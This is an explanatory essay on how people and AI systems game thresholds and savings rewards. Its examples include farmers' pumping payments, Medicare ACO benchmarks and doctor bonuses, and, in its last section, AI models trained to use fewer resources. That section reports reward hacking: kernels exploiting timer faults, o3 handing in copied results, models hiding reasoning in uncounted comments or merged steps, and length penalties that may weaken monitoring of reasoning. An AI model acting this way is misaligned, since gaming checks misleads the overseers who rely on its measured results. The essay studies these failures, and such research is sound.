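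To deter tampering, the researchers put stickers over the easiest places to disconnect the meters, so that a farmer who removed a meter would tear the sticker and lose any further payments. They also gave every farmer, whether or not they were being paid to pump less, 100 rupees for each meter still in place at the end. The meters measured hours of pumping, and a stronger pump draws more water in an hour, but a farmer couldn't install a new pump without removing the meter. A farmer with a second, unmetered farm could still have pumped more there.

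Each benchmark was based on pumping in the month before farmers learned whether they would be paid. They all knew that a lottery for conservation payments was coming, so some might have run their pumps longer to inflate their benchmarks. But that would have been a gamble, because each farmer had about an even chance of ending up in the unpaid group.

The payments came to 6.1 rupees per kilowatt-hour saved, slightly more than the local utility's average supply cost of 5.4 rupees. This comparison leaves out the cost of installing and reading the meters, but also the value of the water left in the ground.

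Hagerty and Zucker randomly set farmers' pumping benchmarks either 15% above or 15% below what their formula suggested. Each hour of pumping actually saved cost 71 rupees under the lower, stricter benchmark and about 173 under the higher, more lenient one. Farmers were paid an average rate of 75 rupees an hour, so under the strict benchmark the scheme paid for about as many hours as it saved. Under the lenient one, fewer than half of the paid hours were real savings, and the rest were mostly hours that farmers would not have pumped anyway.

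In this trial, farmers who had pumped a lot before the payments began seemed to save more under the strict benchmark, perhaps because they had to cut further to earn the same money. Hagerty and Zucker had not planned that comparison, and across all farmers the effect of the benchmark on pumping was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A strict benchmark could also lead farmers to give up.

### A lottery for using less water

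A trial in Livingstone, Zambia, used a target much more like California's. For *Environmental Externalities and Free-riding in the Household* (2018), Jack, Jayachandran and Rao worked with the local water company and recruited 1,282 married couples. They told a randomly chosen group that any household using at least 30% less water than in an earlier two-month period would enter a monthly lottery. Each qualifying household had at least a 1 in 20 chance of winning 300 kwacha, about $30.

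The chance of winning was worth only about 15 kwacha ($1.50), but that was about 18% of a typical monthly water charge of about 85 kwacha. California offered 20% for an easier target. The lottery reduced average water use by 6.2%, or a little over one cubic meter a month for a typical household. Most households would still have been far from a 30% cut, and some probably saved water without entering the lottery.

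Jack and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens inside a household. A husband who takes shorter showers bears all the inconvenience but shares the savings with his wife, who can't easily tell how much water he used. This resembles the cost-pool problem on a very small scale. To measure how much spouses cared about each other's interests, the researchers gave each of them money that they could share with the other. Couples who shared more accounted for almost all the fall in water use.

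The lottery may also have worked better when the researchers told only the wife about it. Water use then fell about twice as much as when they told only the husband or both together, although the difference was not statistically significant. Husbands were responsible for the bill in most of these households, so their wives usually had less to gain from saving water until the lottery offered them a reward of their own.

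The researchers made the offer after the reference months had passed, so households could not have inflated their baselines to make the target easier to meet. A household could have lowered its reading without saving any water by collecting it from a neighbor's tap, but that would have taken a lot of effort every day for a 1 in 20 chance of $30.

### Billing each flat for its own use

Some of the largest savings came from schemes with no target. In many apartment buildings, the landlord includes electricity in the rent or divides a single bill among the tenants. If 20 flats split a bill equally, a tenant who uses $1 less electricity saves 5 cents, and the other 19 share the remaining 95 cents. If the rent includes electricity, the tenant saves nothing.

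In *Consequences of a price incentive on free riding and electric energy consumption*, Elinder, Escobar and Petré (2017) studied a private housing company that installed meters in about 800 flats and began charging tenants for their own electricity. They compared these flats with about 1,000 that already had individual bills. Annual electricity use in the newly metered flats fell by about 25%.

Almost all of the reduction came from tenants who had used a lot of electricity. Use fell as soon as tenants learned that they would have to pay for it. Elinder and colleagues estimated that the change cost one cent per kilowatt-hour saved, and that every dollar spent on it prevented $2 worth of air pollution, including carbon dioxide emissions.

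The same approach reduced hot-water use. Uppsala University's *Can individual billing reduce water waste?* (2025) describes a study of several hundred flats in Kumla, Sweden, between 2012 and 2016. The households shared a water bill until the landlord introduced individual meters, and their hot-water use then fell by about 18%.

Tenants who are billed individually can still shift some of their use elsewhere. A tenant could charge a phone at work or shower at the gym, and the meter in the flat would record a saving. But tenants probably could not move a quarter of their annual electricity use out of their homes this way.

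### What separates the two groups

The lottery in Livingstone, Zambia, had a threshold and still reduced water use, so having a threshold doesn't explain which schemes worked. The size of the reward doesn't explain it either, since it was about the same share of the bill in Livingstone as on the California coast.

A better explanation is how easily people could change the reading without changing what they used. In Charlottesville they only had to press down on a bag, and at Lincoln someone only had to turn down a generator. A farmer in Gujarat who wanted a lower reading had to run the pump for less time, find unmetered water or tamper with a meter that researchers inspected every month. Running the pump less was probably easiest for most farmers.

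The successful schemes also gave people little or no influence over their baseline. Individual bills need no baseline, and the farmers' and Zambian couples' baselines were set before they knew whether they would benefit. California's were too, so preventing people from manipulating the baseline is not enough. People also need some use they can cut without much hardship, such as air conditioning in inland California or the very high electricity use of some tenants. Coastal households in California had little they could easily cut, and their rebates mostly paid for chance variation in use.

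An ordinary bill handles chance better than a rebate because it rises as well as falls with use. A tenant who is away in July pays less that month, and one who has guests in August pays more, whereas a rebate rewards the first without charging the second. The payments in Gujarat had the same flaw, and Hagerty and Zucker could only limit its cost by setting strict benchmarks. But individual bills make heavy users worse off, while a payment for saving doesn't raise any participant's bill, so governments often prefer it where higher prices would cause protests.

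The trials in Gujarat and Zambia were also short. The farmers' payments lasted three months and the water lottery no more than about eight, so participants had little reason to consider how this year's readings might affect next year's target. A permanent scheme would eventually have to update its targets as farmers changed their crops or households grew. If it based the new targets on recent use, farmers would have a reason to pump more in the months used to set them.

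## What happens when doctors and hospitals are paid for spending less than a benchmark?

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has been setting and updating spending targets for more than a decade. Its Shared Savings Program pays groups of doctors and hospitals when their patients cost less than a benchmark based on past spending. The program is meant to reduce wasteful spending, such as when a second doctor repeats a test because nobody passed on the first result. But a group can also spend less by leaving out care that patients need, and it's impossible to tell from the spending figures alone whether a group cut waste or needed care.

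### How the benchmark and the payment work

These groups are called accountable care organizations, or ACOs. At the start of 2026 there were 511 of them, covering 12.6 million people, according to *2026 shared savings program fast facts* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Joining is voluntary for doctors, and most patients never sign up. After the year ends, CMS assigns each patient to the ACO that provided the largest share of their primary care (Reddig, *Designing Physician Incentives and the Cost-Quality Tradeoff*, 2024). The ACO is responsible for everything Medicare spent on that patient, including bills from hospitals outside the group.

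CMS bases a new ACO's benchmark on what Medicare spent, in each of the previous three years, on the patients the ACO would have had. It adjusts the figures for national spending growth and for how sick the patients were, then averages them with weights of 10%, 30% and 60%, from the earliest year to the latest. If the adjusted figures are $11,400, $11,800 and $12,200 per patient, the benchmark is $12,000 per patient, or $120 million a year for an ACO with 10,000 patients, before CMS updates it for later growth.

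An ACO usually has to beat its benchmark by a minimum savings rate to earn anything. For ACOs that do not have to repay any overspending, this minimum has ranged from 2% for the largest to 3.9% for the smallest. ACOs that have to repay some of it can choose a lower minimum, including zero. An ACO that reaches its minimum receives a share of the whole saving, not just the part above the minimum, and this creates a notch.

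National Law Review's *What CMS's 2027 Fee Schedule Changes Mean for Shared Savings Program ACOs* (2026) gives the current shares. For agreements starting in 2027 or later, an ACO in Level E of the BASIC track receives 60%, up from 50%. The ENHANCED track, which carries more risk of losses, still pays 75%. If the ACO in the example is hospital-led, in Level E, and has chosen a 2% minimum, it would be paid as follows:

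| Actual spending | Measured saving | ACO receives | Medicare keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $118.0 million | $2.0 million (1.7%) | nothing | $2.0 million |
| $117.6 million | $2.4 million (2%) | $1.44 million | $0.96 million |
| $114.0 million | $6.0 million (5%) | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |

Cutting another $400,000 in spending moves the ACO from the first row to the second and earns it $1.44 million, while Medicare ends up with about $1 million less.

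A low quality score reduces the ACO's share of the savings. If the share fell from 60% to 48%, a 5% saving would earn the ACO $2.88 million instead of $3.6 million. The reduction discourages the ACO from withholding care that the score covers, but not other care.

The minimum savings rate is meant to screen out savings due to luck. Suppose one patient's yearly costs have a standard deviation of $24,000. The average over 10,000 patients then has a standard deviation of $240, or 2% of a $12,000 benchmark, so about 16% of ACOs this size would pass a 2% minimum without changing anything. With 60,000 patients, fewer than 1% would. Small ACOs that don't share in losses therefore face a higher minimum.

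### New Jersey's bonuses for doctors

A hospital scheme in New Jersey shows how doctors can lower measured costs by choosing their patients. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum per admission, based on the diagnosis, but pays doctors for each service, which gives doctors a reason to do more and hospitals a reason to do less. From July 2009, twelve hospitals tried to align these incentives by paying doctors bonuses for keeping down the hospital's costs for admitted Medicare patients.

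*How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?* (Alexander 2017), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, describes how the scheme sorted patients into types by diagnosis and severity and set a maximum bonus for each type. The maximum was larger for types whose costs had varied widely before the scheme began, and it averaged $444 for a non-surgical patient and $702 for a surgical one. Doctors received more of the maximum the lower their patient's costs were. They received nothing if costs were too high, but never paid a penalty.

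The wide variation in costs, which the designers took as a sign of waste, is partly due to some patients being sicker than others with the same diagnosis and severity level. A doctor who can tell which patients are healthier can earn a larger bonus by admitting them, or by sending them to a hospital that pays bonuses. Many New Jersey doctors could choose where to send patients, since they worked at more than two hospitals on average.

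Alexander used records of about 1.7 million admissions of Medicare patients to New Jersey hospitals from 2006 to 2013. The analysis compared changes at participating hospitals with changes at other hospitals, allowing for lasting differences between doctors. It measured patients' health from the diagnoses recorded at their earlier hospital visits, so doctors could not affect the measure by how they recorded the current visit.

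After the bonuses began, non-surgical patients admitted to participating hospitals were healthier than before, relative to those admitted elsewhere. Their average score on the Charlson index, which predicts a patient's risk of death based on existing illnesses, fell by 0.09, a small shift compared with the whole-sample average of 2.67. Among patients of similar health, Alexander found no reduction in total costs, length of stay or scans.

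This comparison would miss the effect if doctors had cut costs at every hospital where they worked. To test this, Alexander compared doctors with more and less exposure to the bonuses. Costs had, if anything, risen with exposure.

An early official evaluation had reported that costs per admission fell by 8%, and the scheme expanded to 23 hospitals partly because of such results. But that evaluation only compared participating hospitals before and after the scheme began. Suppose two hospitals each treat 50 healthier patients at $6,000 and 50 sicker ones at $12,000, for an average of $9,000. If doctors send 12 of the healthier patients from the second hospital to the first, and 12 of the sicker ones the other way, the first hospital's average falls by 8% to $8,280. The second hospital's average rises by the same amount, so total spending is unchanged. In New Jersey, this kind of sorting probably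 explains only part of the 8%, because patients' measured health changed little. The rest may reflect other changes over the period.

The bonuses could have led doctors to deny patients care they needed, in addition to providing unnecessary treatment, which was thought to be the main harm. The rules did not allow total admissions to rise, so in Alexander's model doctors make room for healthy patients, who bring a bonus, by turning away moderately sick patients they would previously have admitted. The healthy patients gain little from a hospital stay and risk catching an infection there.

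### Selection, coding and exit among ACOs

ACOs have less scope to choose their patients because they do not know exactly which patients count until the year ends, and each patient's costs include a whole year of care from any provider. Reddig cites a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues that looked for changes in patient mix after a provider joined an ACO and found no evidence of selection.

Some clinicians bill through two businesses, only one of which belongs to an ACO. Such a clinician could currently keep an expensive patient out of the ACO's figures by billing that patient's visits through the other business. This will become harder in 2028. National Law Review reports that CMS will then stop counting those outside charges when it assigns patients to ACOs, provided the same clinician also treats the patient through the ACO.

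An ACO can also make its patients look sicker on paper. CMS adjusts the benchmark using risk scores, which it calculates partly from the diagnoses that doctors record. If more thorough recording raised the risk scores in the example by 2%, the benchmark would rise from $120 million to $122.4 million, and an ACO that had saved nothing would almost reach the 2% minimum. CMS limits how much rising scores can raise a benchmark. Lee and colleagues' finding offers little reassurance here, because coding changes the patients' records without changing who the patients are. More thorough recording isn't always gaming, since a doctor who finally writes down a patient's diabetes may also start treating it.

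An ACO could also inflate its baseline, as the Lincoln paper company did. The last year before a five-year agreement has a 60% weight in the benchmark, so an extra dollar spent that year raises the benchmark by about 60 cents a year, or $3 over the agreement. An ACO that keeps 60% of its savings could gain up to $1.80 from this, and its members would also have been paid for providing the care. It is hard to tell whether ACOs do this. Alexander found no sign that doctors in New Jersey had raised their charges in 2011, which became the base year for the expanded scheme, but they would have had to guess that 2011 would count.

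Exit may be a bigger problem than any of these. ACOs that expect to lose money can leave, and the rest will then look better on average even if none has improved. CMS's *2026 Medicare Accountable Care Organization Initiatives Participation Highlights* (2026) lists 476 ACOs in 2025 and 511 in 2026, 72 of them new. At least 37 of the 2025 ACOs must therefore have left, merged or failed to renew, though not necessarily because they were losing money.

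Overspending is also harder to penalize because ACOs can leave. Reddig built a statistical model of how ACO members choose what to spend, and used it to simulate different contracts. Among ACOs that stayed, penalties for overspending raised savings by $144 per patient. But once Reddig accounted for ACOs leaving to avoid penalties, expected savings were higher without the penalties. CMS is nevertheless moving toward penalties. Under a rule described in CMS (2025), ACOs whose agreements start in 2027 or later can participate for at most five years without the risk of losses, down from seven.

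### How much have ACOs really saved?

The official results keep improving. The programme saved $7.4 billion in 2025, nearly $1 billion more than the year before, according to *Medicare ACO program posts $2.5B in savings as CMS pushes growth* (LaPointe, 2026). Medicare kept $2.5 billion, so about two thirds went to the ACOs. In 2024, the programme saved $643 per patient before payments to ACOs and $241 after them, according to *Medicare ACOs saved $2.4B in 2024, setting a new record for the program* (Fierce Healthcare, 2025). Three quarters of ACOs earned a payment that year.

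These figures compare spending with the benchmark, so they are only as accurate as the benchmark. One part of the formula for updating benchmarks was set in advance from forecasts of spending growth. In November 2026 CMS decided that this part could be no more than one percentage point below actual national growth. According to National Law Review, CMS applied this floor retroactively to ACOs that had started since 2024, and delayed the 2025 results to do so. Correcting a poor forecast is reasonable, but a benchmark 1% higher would add $1.2 million to the measured saving of the ACO in the example with no change in care. Some of the 2025 record may therefore have come from the new rule.

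In a review of studies cited by Reddig, independent estimates ranged from a saving of $857 per patient to an additional cost of $107. In Reddig's own simulations, the best contract without penalties saved $47 per patient and the best one with penalties saved $191, assuming no providers left the program. Even $191 is only about 1.7% of average Medicare spending per person in 2021.

Savings are likely to be small partly because Medicare pays the reward to the group, not to the doctor who makes the saving. The 511 ACOs include about 688,000 physicians and other practitioners, or roughly 1,350 each. If an ACO with a 60% share of savings divided its payment equally among them, a doctor who avoided $1,000 of spending would receive about 45 cents. Under ordinary Medicare rules, the same doctor could lose a fee by doing less. Incentives this weak also leave individual doctors little to gain from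 gaming, which is one reason Weisbrod (2025), in *Financial Rewards for Health Care Program Outcomes*, prefers weak rewards.

There is little evidence that ACOs have saved money by withholding needed care. Reddig estimated that fewer than a third of them face a trade-off between cost and quality, and in Reddig's simulations, changing the incentives hardly affected quality scores. In CMS's *Performance Year 2024 Financial and Quality Results* (2025), patients' ratings of how quickly they could get care were better for ACOs than for comparable physician groups in every year of the survey since 2019. Neither finding is conclusive, because Reddig had to infer patients' health from the programme's own quality scores, and better-run practices may have been more likely to join an ACO.

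The programme probably saves some money, but less than the official total. The New Jersey result isn't strong evidence against it, because doctors there could earn a bonus on each patient and often had a choice of hospital.

ACOs also face the ratchet effect when CMS resets their benchmarks. Suppose an ACO with a benchmark of $12,000 per patient spends $11,400 throughout its agreement. If CMS based the next benchmark only on this spending, it would be about $11,400, leaving aside inflation. CMS softens the ratchet by accounting for regional spending and giving credit for past savings. Under the old 50% credit, the new benchmark would be $11,700. The 2027 rule raises the credit to 75%, which would make the benchmark $11,850.

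Medicare bears the cost of these changes. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes Major Changes Designed To Grow The Medicare Shared Savings Program* (2026) reports a CMS estimate that the new rules as a whole will increase payments to ACOs by about $1.1 billion a year. A separate Medicare model called LEAD, starting in 2027, will go further and not reset benchmarks in this way for ten years, according to TechTarget's *REACH ACOs save $2.5B as model prepares for LEAD shift* (2026). ACOs will then have less reason to hold back on savings, but Medicare could still be paying in 2036 for a saving made in 2027.

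### Thresholds for patients

In health insurance, "cost-sharing" usually means the part of the bill that patients pay. A typical American plan has two thresholds. Patients pay the full price of care until they reach the first, the deductible, and then pay a percentage of each further bill, called coinsurance. Once their payments reach the second, the out-of-pocket maximum, the rest of the year's care is free.

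*The Generosity Paradox* (Park, 2026) shows that raising the deductible, which is meant to make people use less care, can have the opposite effect on patients near the out-of-pocket maximum. In a plan with 10% coinsurance and a $2,000 maximum, a patient with a $500 deductible pays the first $500 and then 10% of the next $15,000, so care becomes free after $15,500. With a $1,500 deductible, care becomes free after $6,500.

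In Park's model, patients use more care as its price to them falls. A patient with $10,000 of health needs would use about $12,370 of care when paying 10% of the price, and $12,630 when it is free. This patient reaches free care under the $1,500 deductible but not under the $500 one, so the less generous plan raises spending by about $260. A patient with $1,000 of needs would instead use less care under the higher deductible, $1,000 rather than about $1,240.

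In this example, raising the deductible leads healthier patients, with needs of roughly $450 to $1,340, to use less care and sicker patients, with needs of $5,200 to $12,400, to use more. Other patients' use does not change. The effect on total spending therefore depends on how many patients are in each group.

The argument assumes that the out-of-pocket maximum stays the same when the deductible rises and that patients think ahead. In the simpler version, patients know at the start of the year how much care they will need, and in a more realistic one they forecast it as the year goes on. If patients respond only to what they pay today, the effect largely disappears. Park cites evidence for both kinds of behavior. The estimates of total spending are simulations based on data from one large employer, so they show that the effect could be important, but not that it has raised spending anywhere.

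Cost-sharing can cause both kinds of harm. In Park's model, the additional care that sicker patients use is wasteful because it is worth less to them than it costs. Patients who cut back under a higher deductible may go without care they need. Alexander notes ample evidence that people moved into high-deductible plans reduce valuable treatment as well as treatment of little value. Legal 500 reports that from early 2027 ACOs can apply to help some patients pay their share of bills for doctors' visits and other outpatient care. An ACO might find this worthwhile if skipping an appointment would lead to an expensive hospital stay.

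### When more use brings more money

Some thresholds in health insurance reward higher measured use of care. In the insurance markets created by the 2010 US health reform, regulators transfer money from insurers with healthier members to insurers with sicker ones, a practice called risk adjustment. Without it, insurers could profit by driving sick people away, for instance by leaving the specialists they need out of the plan. The formula estimates how sick members are partly from the care they use, so an insurer may be paid more for a member who fills a prescription for an HIV drug. That gives insurers a reason to encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

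Requiring more use before the payment starts, such as 90 days' supply of the drug instead of a single prescription, can strengthen the incentive to game that it is meant to weaken, as Politzer explains in *Utilization Thresholds in Risk Adjustment Systems*. More patients may be just below the new threshold than were just below the old one. The payment for each patient may also rise, because it now reflects the average cost of only the heavier users.

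Suppose an insurer can persuade doctors to add up to 30 days' supply of a drug for each patient, and ignore the cost of the drug. If any prescription brings in $2,000, and 40 members have the diagnosis but no prescription, the insurer could gain $80,000. If the threshold is 90 days, the payment might be $3,000, and 100 members might have between 60 and 89 days' supply, so the insurer could gain $300,000. If the threshold is 180 days, the payment might be $4,000, but with only 10 members within 30 days of it, the insurer could gain $40,000.

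Politzer tested thresholds for ten groups of drugs, using insurance claims from 2015 to 2017. For six of them, some higher threshold improved the prediction of patients' costs and reduced the potential gain from gaming by 25% to 96%. The best threshold ranged from 30 days for hepatitis C drugs to 210 days for diabetes drugs other than insulin. For the other four, including insulin, the formula predicted costs best with no minimum. For some drugs, regular use may mean the disease is under control, so the patients who use the most can be the cheapest to insure.

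These figures measure what insurers could gain, not what they did. Politzer also points out that this kind of gaming may sometimes help patients. Some of the 40 members with a diagnosis but no prescription may need the drug, and an insurer seeking the payment would have a reason to make sure they got it.

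## How do AI systems trained to use fewer resources game the measurement?

AI developers often reward a model for using less of a resource, such as reasoning tokens, program running time or the electricity a cooling system draws. Reinforcement learning makes the model's highest-scoring attempts more likely. If a few attempts happen to lower the measured use without saving anything, training reinforces them as it would a real saving, whether or not the model understands the reward.

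### Putting resource use into the reward

The simplest rule charges for every unit:

reward = task score − λ × use

Here λ is the penalty per unit of resource used. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common version for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus a small penalty for each token, and a wrong answer receives 0 regardless of length.

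Another rule charges only for use above a budget:

reward = task score − λ × max(0, use − budget)

The last term is zero until use passes the budget, so the budget is a kink. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the budget for each question at the median length of the model's own correct answers. Hard questions therefore get a larger budget than easy ones, but shorter answers in one round lower the budget for the next, which creates a ratchet.

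Some developers use a notch instead. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), reasoning that passes a maximum length without reaching an answer earns zero.

Developers can also set a limit and let training find the price. The mathematical framework for this is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps, where each action brings a reward and affects the situation the agent faces next. The constrained version adds a cost to each action, and the problem becomes:

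maximize expected task score, subject to expected use ≤ budget

*LEASH* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning. It raises the penalty on length when answers are longer than the target and lowers it when they are shorter. Because the limit applies to expected use, a model can use 3,000 tokens on a hard problem if it uses few enough on easy ones.

### Moving work out of the count

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer, its budget is 500 tokens, and each token above the budget costs 0.001 points. The developer counts only the tokens in the reasoning, but the model can also write notes to itself as comments in a program. With made-up numbers, it has these options:

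| Way of answering | Counted tokens | Uncounted tokens | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 900 | 0 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Leaving out repetition | 700 | 0 | 90% | 0.70 |
| Skipping steps | 300 | 0 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Moving steps into comments | 300 | 700 | 90% | 0.90 |

The developer wants the model to leave out repetition, and doing so raises the model's reward from 0.50 to 0.70. Moving steps into comments raises the reward to 0.90 because it cuts measured use by two thirds, even though real use rises by 11%, from 900 tokens to 1,000.

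Changing the rule to subtract 0.001 points for every token wouldn't help. Moving steps would still earn the most, at 0.60 points, followed by skipping steps at 0.30 and leaving out repetition at 0.20. Even a model that couldn't hide tokens would therefore learn to skip steps rather than leave out repetition.

If the model is limited to an average of 500 counted tokens, the best honest policy would leave out repetition half the time and skip steps the other half, getting 75% of answers right. By moving steps into comments, the model could get 90% right and stay 200 tokens under the limit. A method like the one in *LEASH* would then relax its penalty, as if the budget were easy to meet.

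### Programs that only look faster

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do the models' calculations using small programs called kernels. Faster kernels save money and electricity, so several groups have used AI to write them, scoring the kernels by their measured speed.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 such programming tasks. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program. At first, the model's programs seemed to be 18 times as fast overall as the reference programs. But 82 of the 250 (33%) had exploited a fault in the timer, which timed only the main queue of work on the chip and missed work that ran elsewhere.

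With the faults corrected, Li and colleagues reported a mean speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. A few programs with very large gains, up to 120 times, raised the mean. If the 168 programs that did not exploit the timer had averaged 3.12 in the first round, the other 82 must have averaged about 48 to bring the overall mean to 18. A developer who kept only the largest measured speed-ups would therefore have kept mostly false ones, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work on extreme errors would predict.

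The corrected figures still depend on the baseline. When Li and colleagues sped up the reference programs with a standard technique called CUDA Graphs, the model's median speedup fell to 1.20 times, and only 147 of 229 programs were meaningfully faster.

The model had also learned to write programs that delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped, solved a smaller problem than the one set, or reused earlier answers. Li and colleagues write that developers can't anticipate such faults and discover them only during training. Developers may miss some even then, since outside users spotted the delayed calculations.

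In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the widely used AI software. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system could bypass the check for correct answers. Sakana AI acknowledged that this had happened "in a number of cases", in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. It apologized, said it had strengthened its tests and promised revised results. The original range is therefore unreliable, and the CUDA-L1 correction can't be used to adjust it because the two systems exploited different faults.

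*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists other observed patterns of gaming. Some programs contained new GPU code but never ran it. Others did nothing and got credit for a result that was already in memory. *Kevin* (2025), a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, sometimes copied the reference program, so its developers added strict rules to catch this. The share of correct programs rose from 56% to 82% over training, so a model can improve at the real task even where gaming is common.

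Models also game running time when nobody is training them on the task. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked models to speed up a script that trains another model, while still producing nearly the same trained model. The tested model could get an excellent time by skipping the training and handing in a copy of the expected result. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* says that METR found gaming in almost 100% of attempts at this task.

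The reproduction used OpenAI's o3, which gamed all 10 runs. Telling o3 that it had to train its own model made no difference. Warning it that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced gaming to 3 runs out of 10. A drop that large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But the gaming came back when the task was reworded as a request from a colleague. Another language model judged which runs were genuine, with only a few checks on its accuracy.

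METR had less success with its own wording changes. Models gamed 80% of runs under the original instructions, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended (reprinted in Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*).

*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports gaming on realistic tasks, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests, some of which give models contradictory tasks that no program could pass without cheating. In the realistic tasks, a model has to speed up existing software, and its program passes if it achieves at least 95% of the speed-up that a human expert did. A program that runs 9 times as fast therefore fails if the expert's runs 10 times as fast, so a small false gain can turn a fail into a pass.

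### What shorter reasoning costs

*Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that some reasoning models write thousands of tokens to answer a question like "What is 2+3?". Cutting most of those tokens saves real computing time, but it is hard to stop before the model starts to leave out reasoning it needs.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to follow a token limit in the user's prompt, so that users could trade accuracy for shorter reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths.

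*INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses a similar reward:

reward = task score − α × |target − length|

This penalizes the model for falling short of the target as well as for exceeding it. If the target is 2,000 tokens and the question needs only 300, the model gets a higher reward by writing another 1,700. The rule makes length predictable but does not keep it low. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes dealing with this by training a Korean model in two stages, first for about 300 steps to match a target, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where it could.

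During training, Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote several answers to the same question and received higher rewards for the shorter ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that models can game such comparisons between answers. In its test of a similar method, the total reward rose early in training while accuracy fell.

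Other methods have saved a lot of tokens at a modest cost. *Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning* penalizes only the tokens that a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a plain charge on every token, mainly to show its weaknesses. The results differ widely:

| Method | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
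|---|---|---|
| *LEASH*, average across tasks | −60% | small, by its own account |
| Wu and colleagues, a set of 500 math problems | −67% | about none |
| *Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning*, smaller model | −28% | −1.6 points |
| The same method, larger model | −40% | −2.5 points |
| Plain charge in *Selective Latent Thinking* | −63% | −18.3 points |

The models and questions also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The model in the last row was very small, and its answers initially averaged only 78 tokens, which left little repetition to remove. The penalty was also high, at 0.005 points per token. At the start, 53.9% of the model's answers were correct, for an average reward of 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147. After 50 training steps, its answers averaged 29 tokens and only 35.6% were correct, but the average reward had risen to 0.356 − 0.147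 = 0.209.

The reward rose by about 42% while accuracy fell by a third. This was not gaming in the sense used here, because the token count was accurate and the model did use less computing. Saving 49 tokens raised the reward more than losing 18 points of accuracy lowered it.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the effects of such training over time. Early on, shorter answers were more likely to be correct, so the penalty mostly removed waste. That link later weakened, and the penalty began to remove useful reasoning. A larger penalty shortened answers faster but also reduced accuracy faster. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* similarly found that accuracy in math and programming peaked at an intermediate length.

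In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA blame the training methods for the lost accuracy. They used the crudest penalty, which cuts off any answer that runs too long, and argue that it works well if developers fix certain problems in training. One is that the reward is too sparse, because so many answers are cut off that the model has few successes to learn from. This is a good reason not to treat every loss of accuracy as an unavoidable result of shorter answers. But better training probably wouldn't help a model with 78-token answers, which has little left to cut.

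### Reasoning that is moved, skipped or hard to read

Wu and colleagues report the clearest case of a model moving its reasoning into a form that the reward did not count. They had found that penalizing tokens could lead models to drop their reasoning late in training and give only the final answer, so they penalized steps instead, treating each paragraph as one step. The penalty applied to every paragraph beyond the number in the shortest correct answer.

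At first the model shortened its answers as intended. Then it began to merge several steps into one paragraph, which lowered the count without removing any reasoning. Residents of Charlottesville did much the same when they packed more garbage into each bag. To address this, Wu and colleagues stopped training once the answers were no longer getting shorter. This relies on a second measurement, total length, which the reward did not include.

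Developers sometimes move reasoning out of the text on purpose. *Selective Latent Thinking* compresses part of it into the model's internal states. This can save computing, but a count of written tokens would overstate the saving because the internal steps take computing too.

Skipped work is easier to find. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes an early 2026 experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math with a length penalty. They then asked it to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. Before the training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

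The reward explains why a shortcut like this can pay. A wrong answer earned zero, and a correct one earned:

1 − 0.4 × σ(z)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer is longer than the average correct answer, and σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than average received a reward of 0.71, and one that was one standard deviation shorter received 0.89. A shortcut that took answers from the longer length to the shorter one would raise the average reward unless it reduced the chance of being correct by more than about a fifth, for example from 94% to below about 75%.

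It's less clear whether length penalties make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch misbehavior, and OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason this may become less effective. In a common test, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as that a Stanford professor favors one answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

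*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reported that models became less open about a hint they were given after training with a length penalty. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* found the opposite, largely because it defined openness differently. The earlier paper checked the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later paper counted a model as open only if it gave the hint as a reason for its answer. The earlier paper's own models became more open by this definition as the penalty increased.

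The later definition is better, because a model can mention the professor, say it will think independently and then follow the hint anyway. But the results also depended heavily on where the hint appeared in the question, and the researchers tested only small models. The finding is little more than a reason to doubt that length penalties always hide a model's motives.

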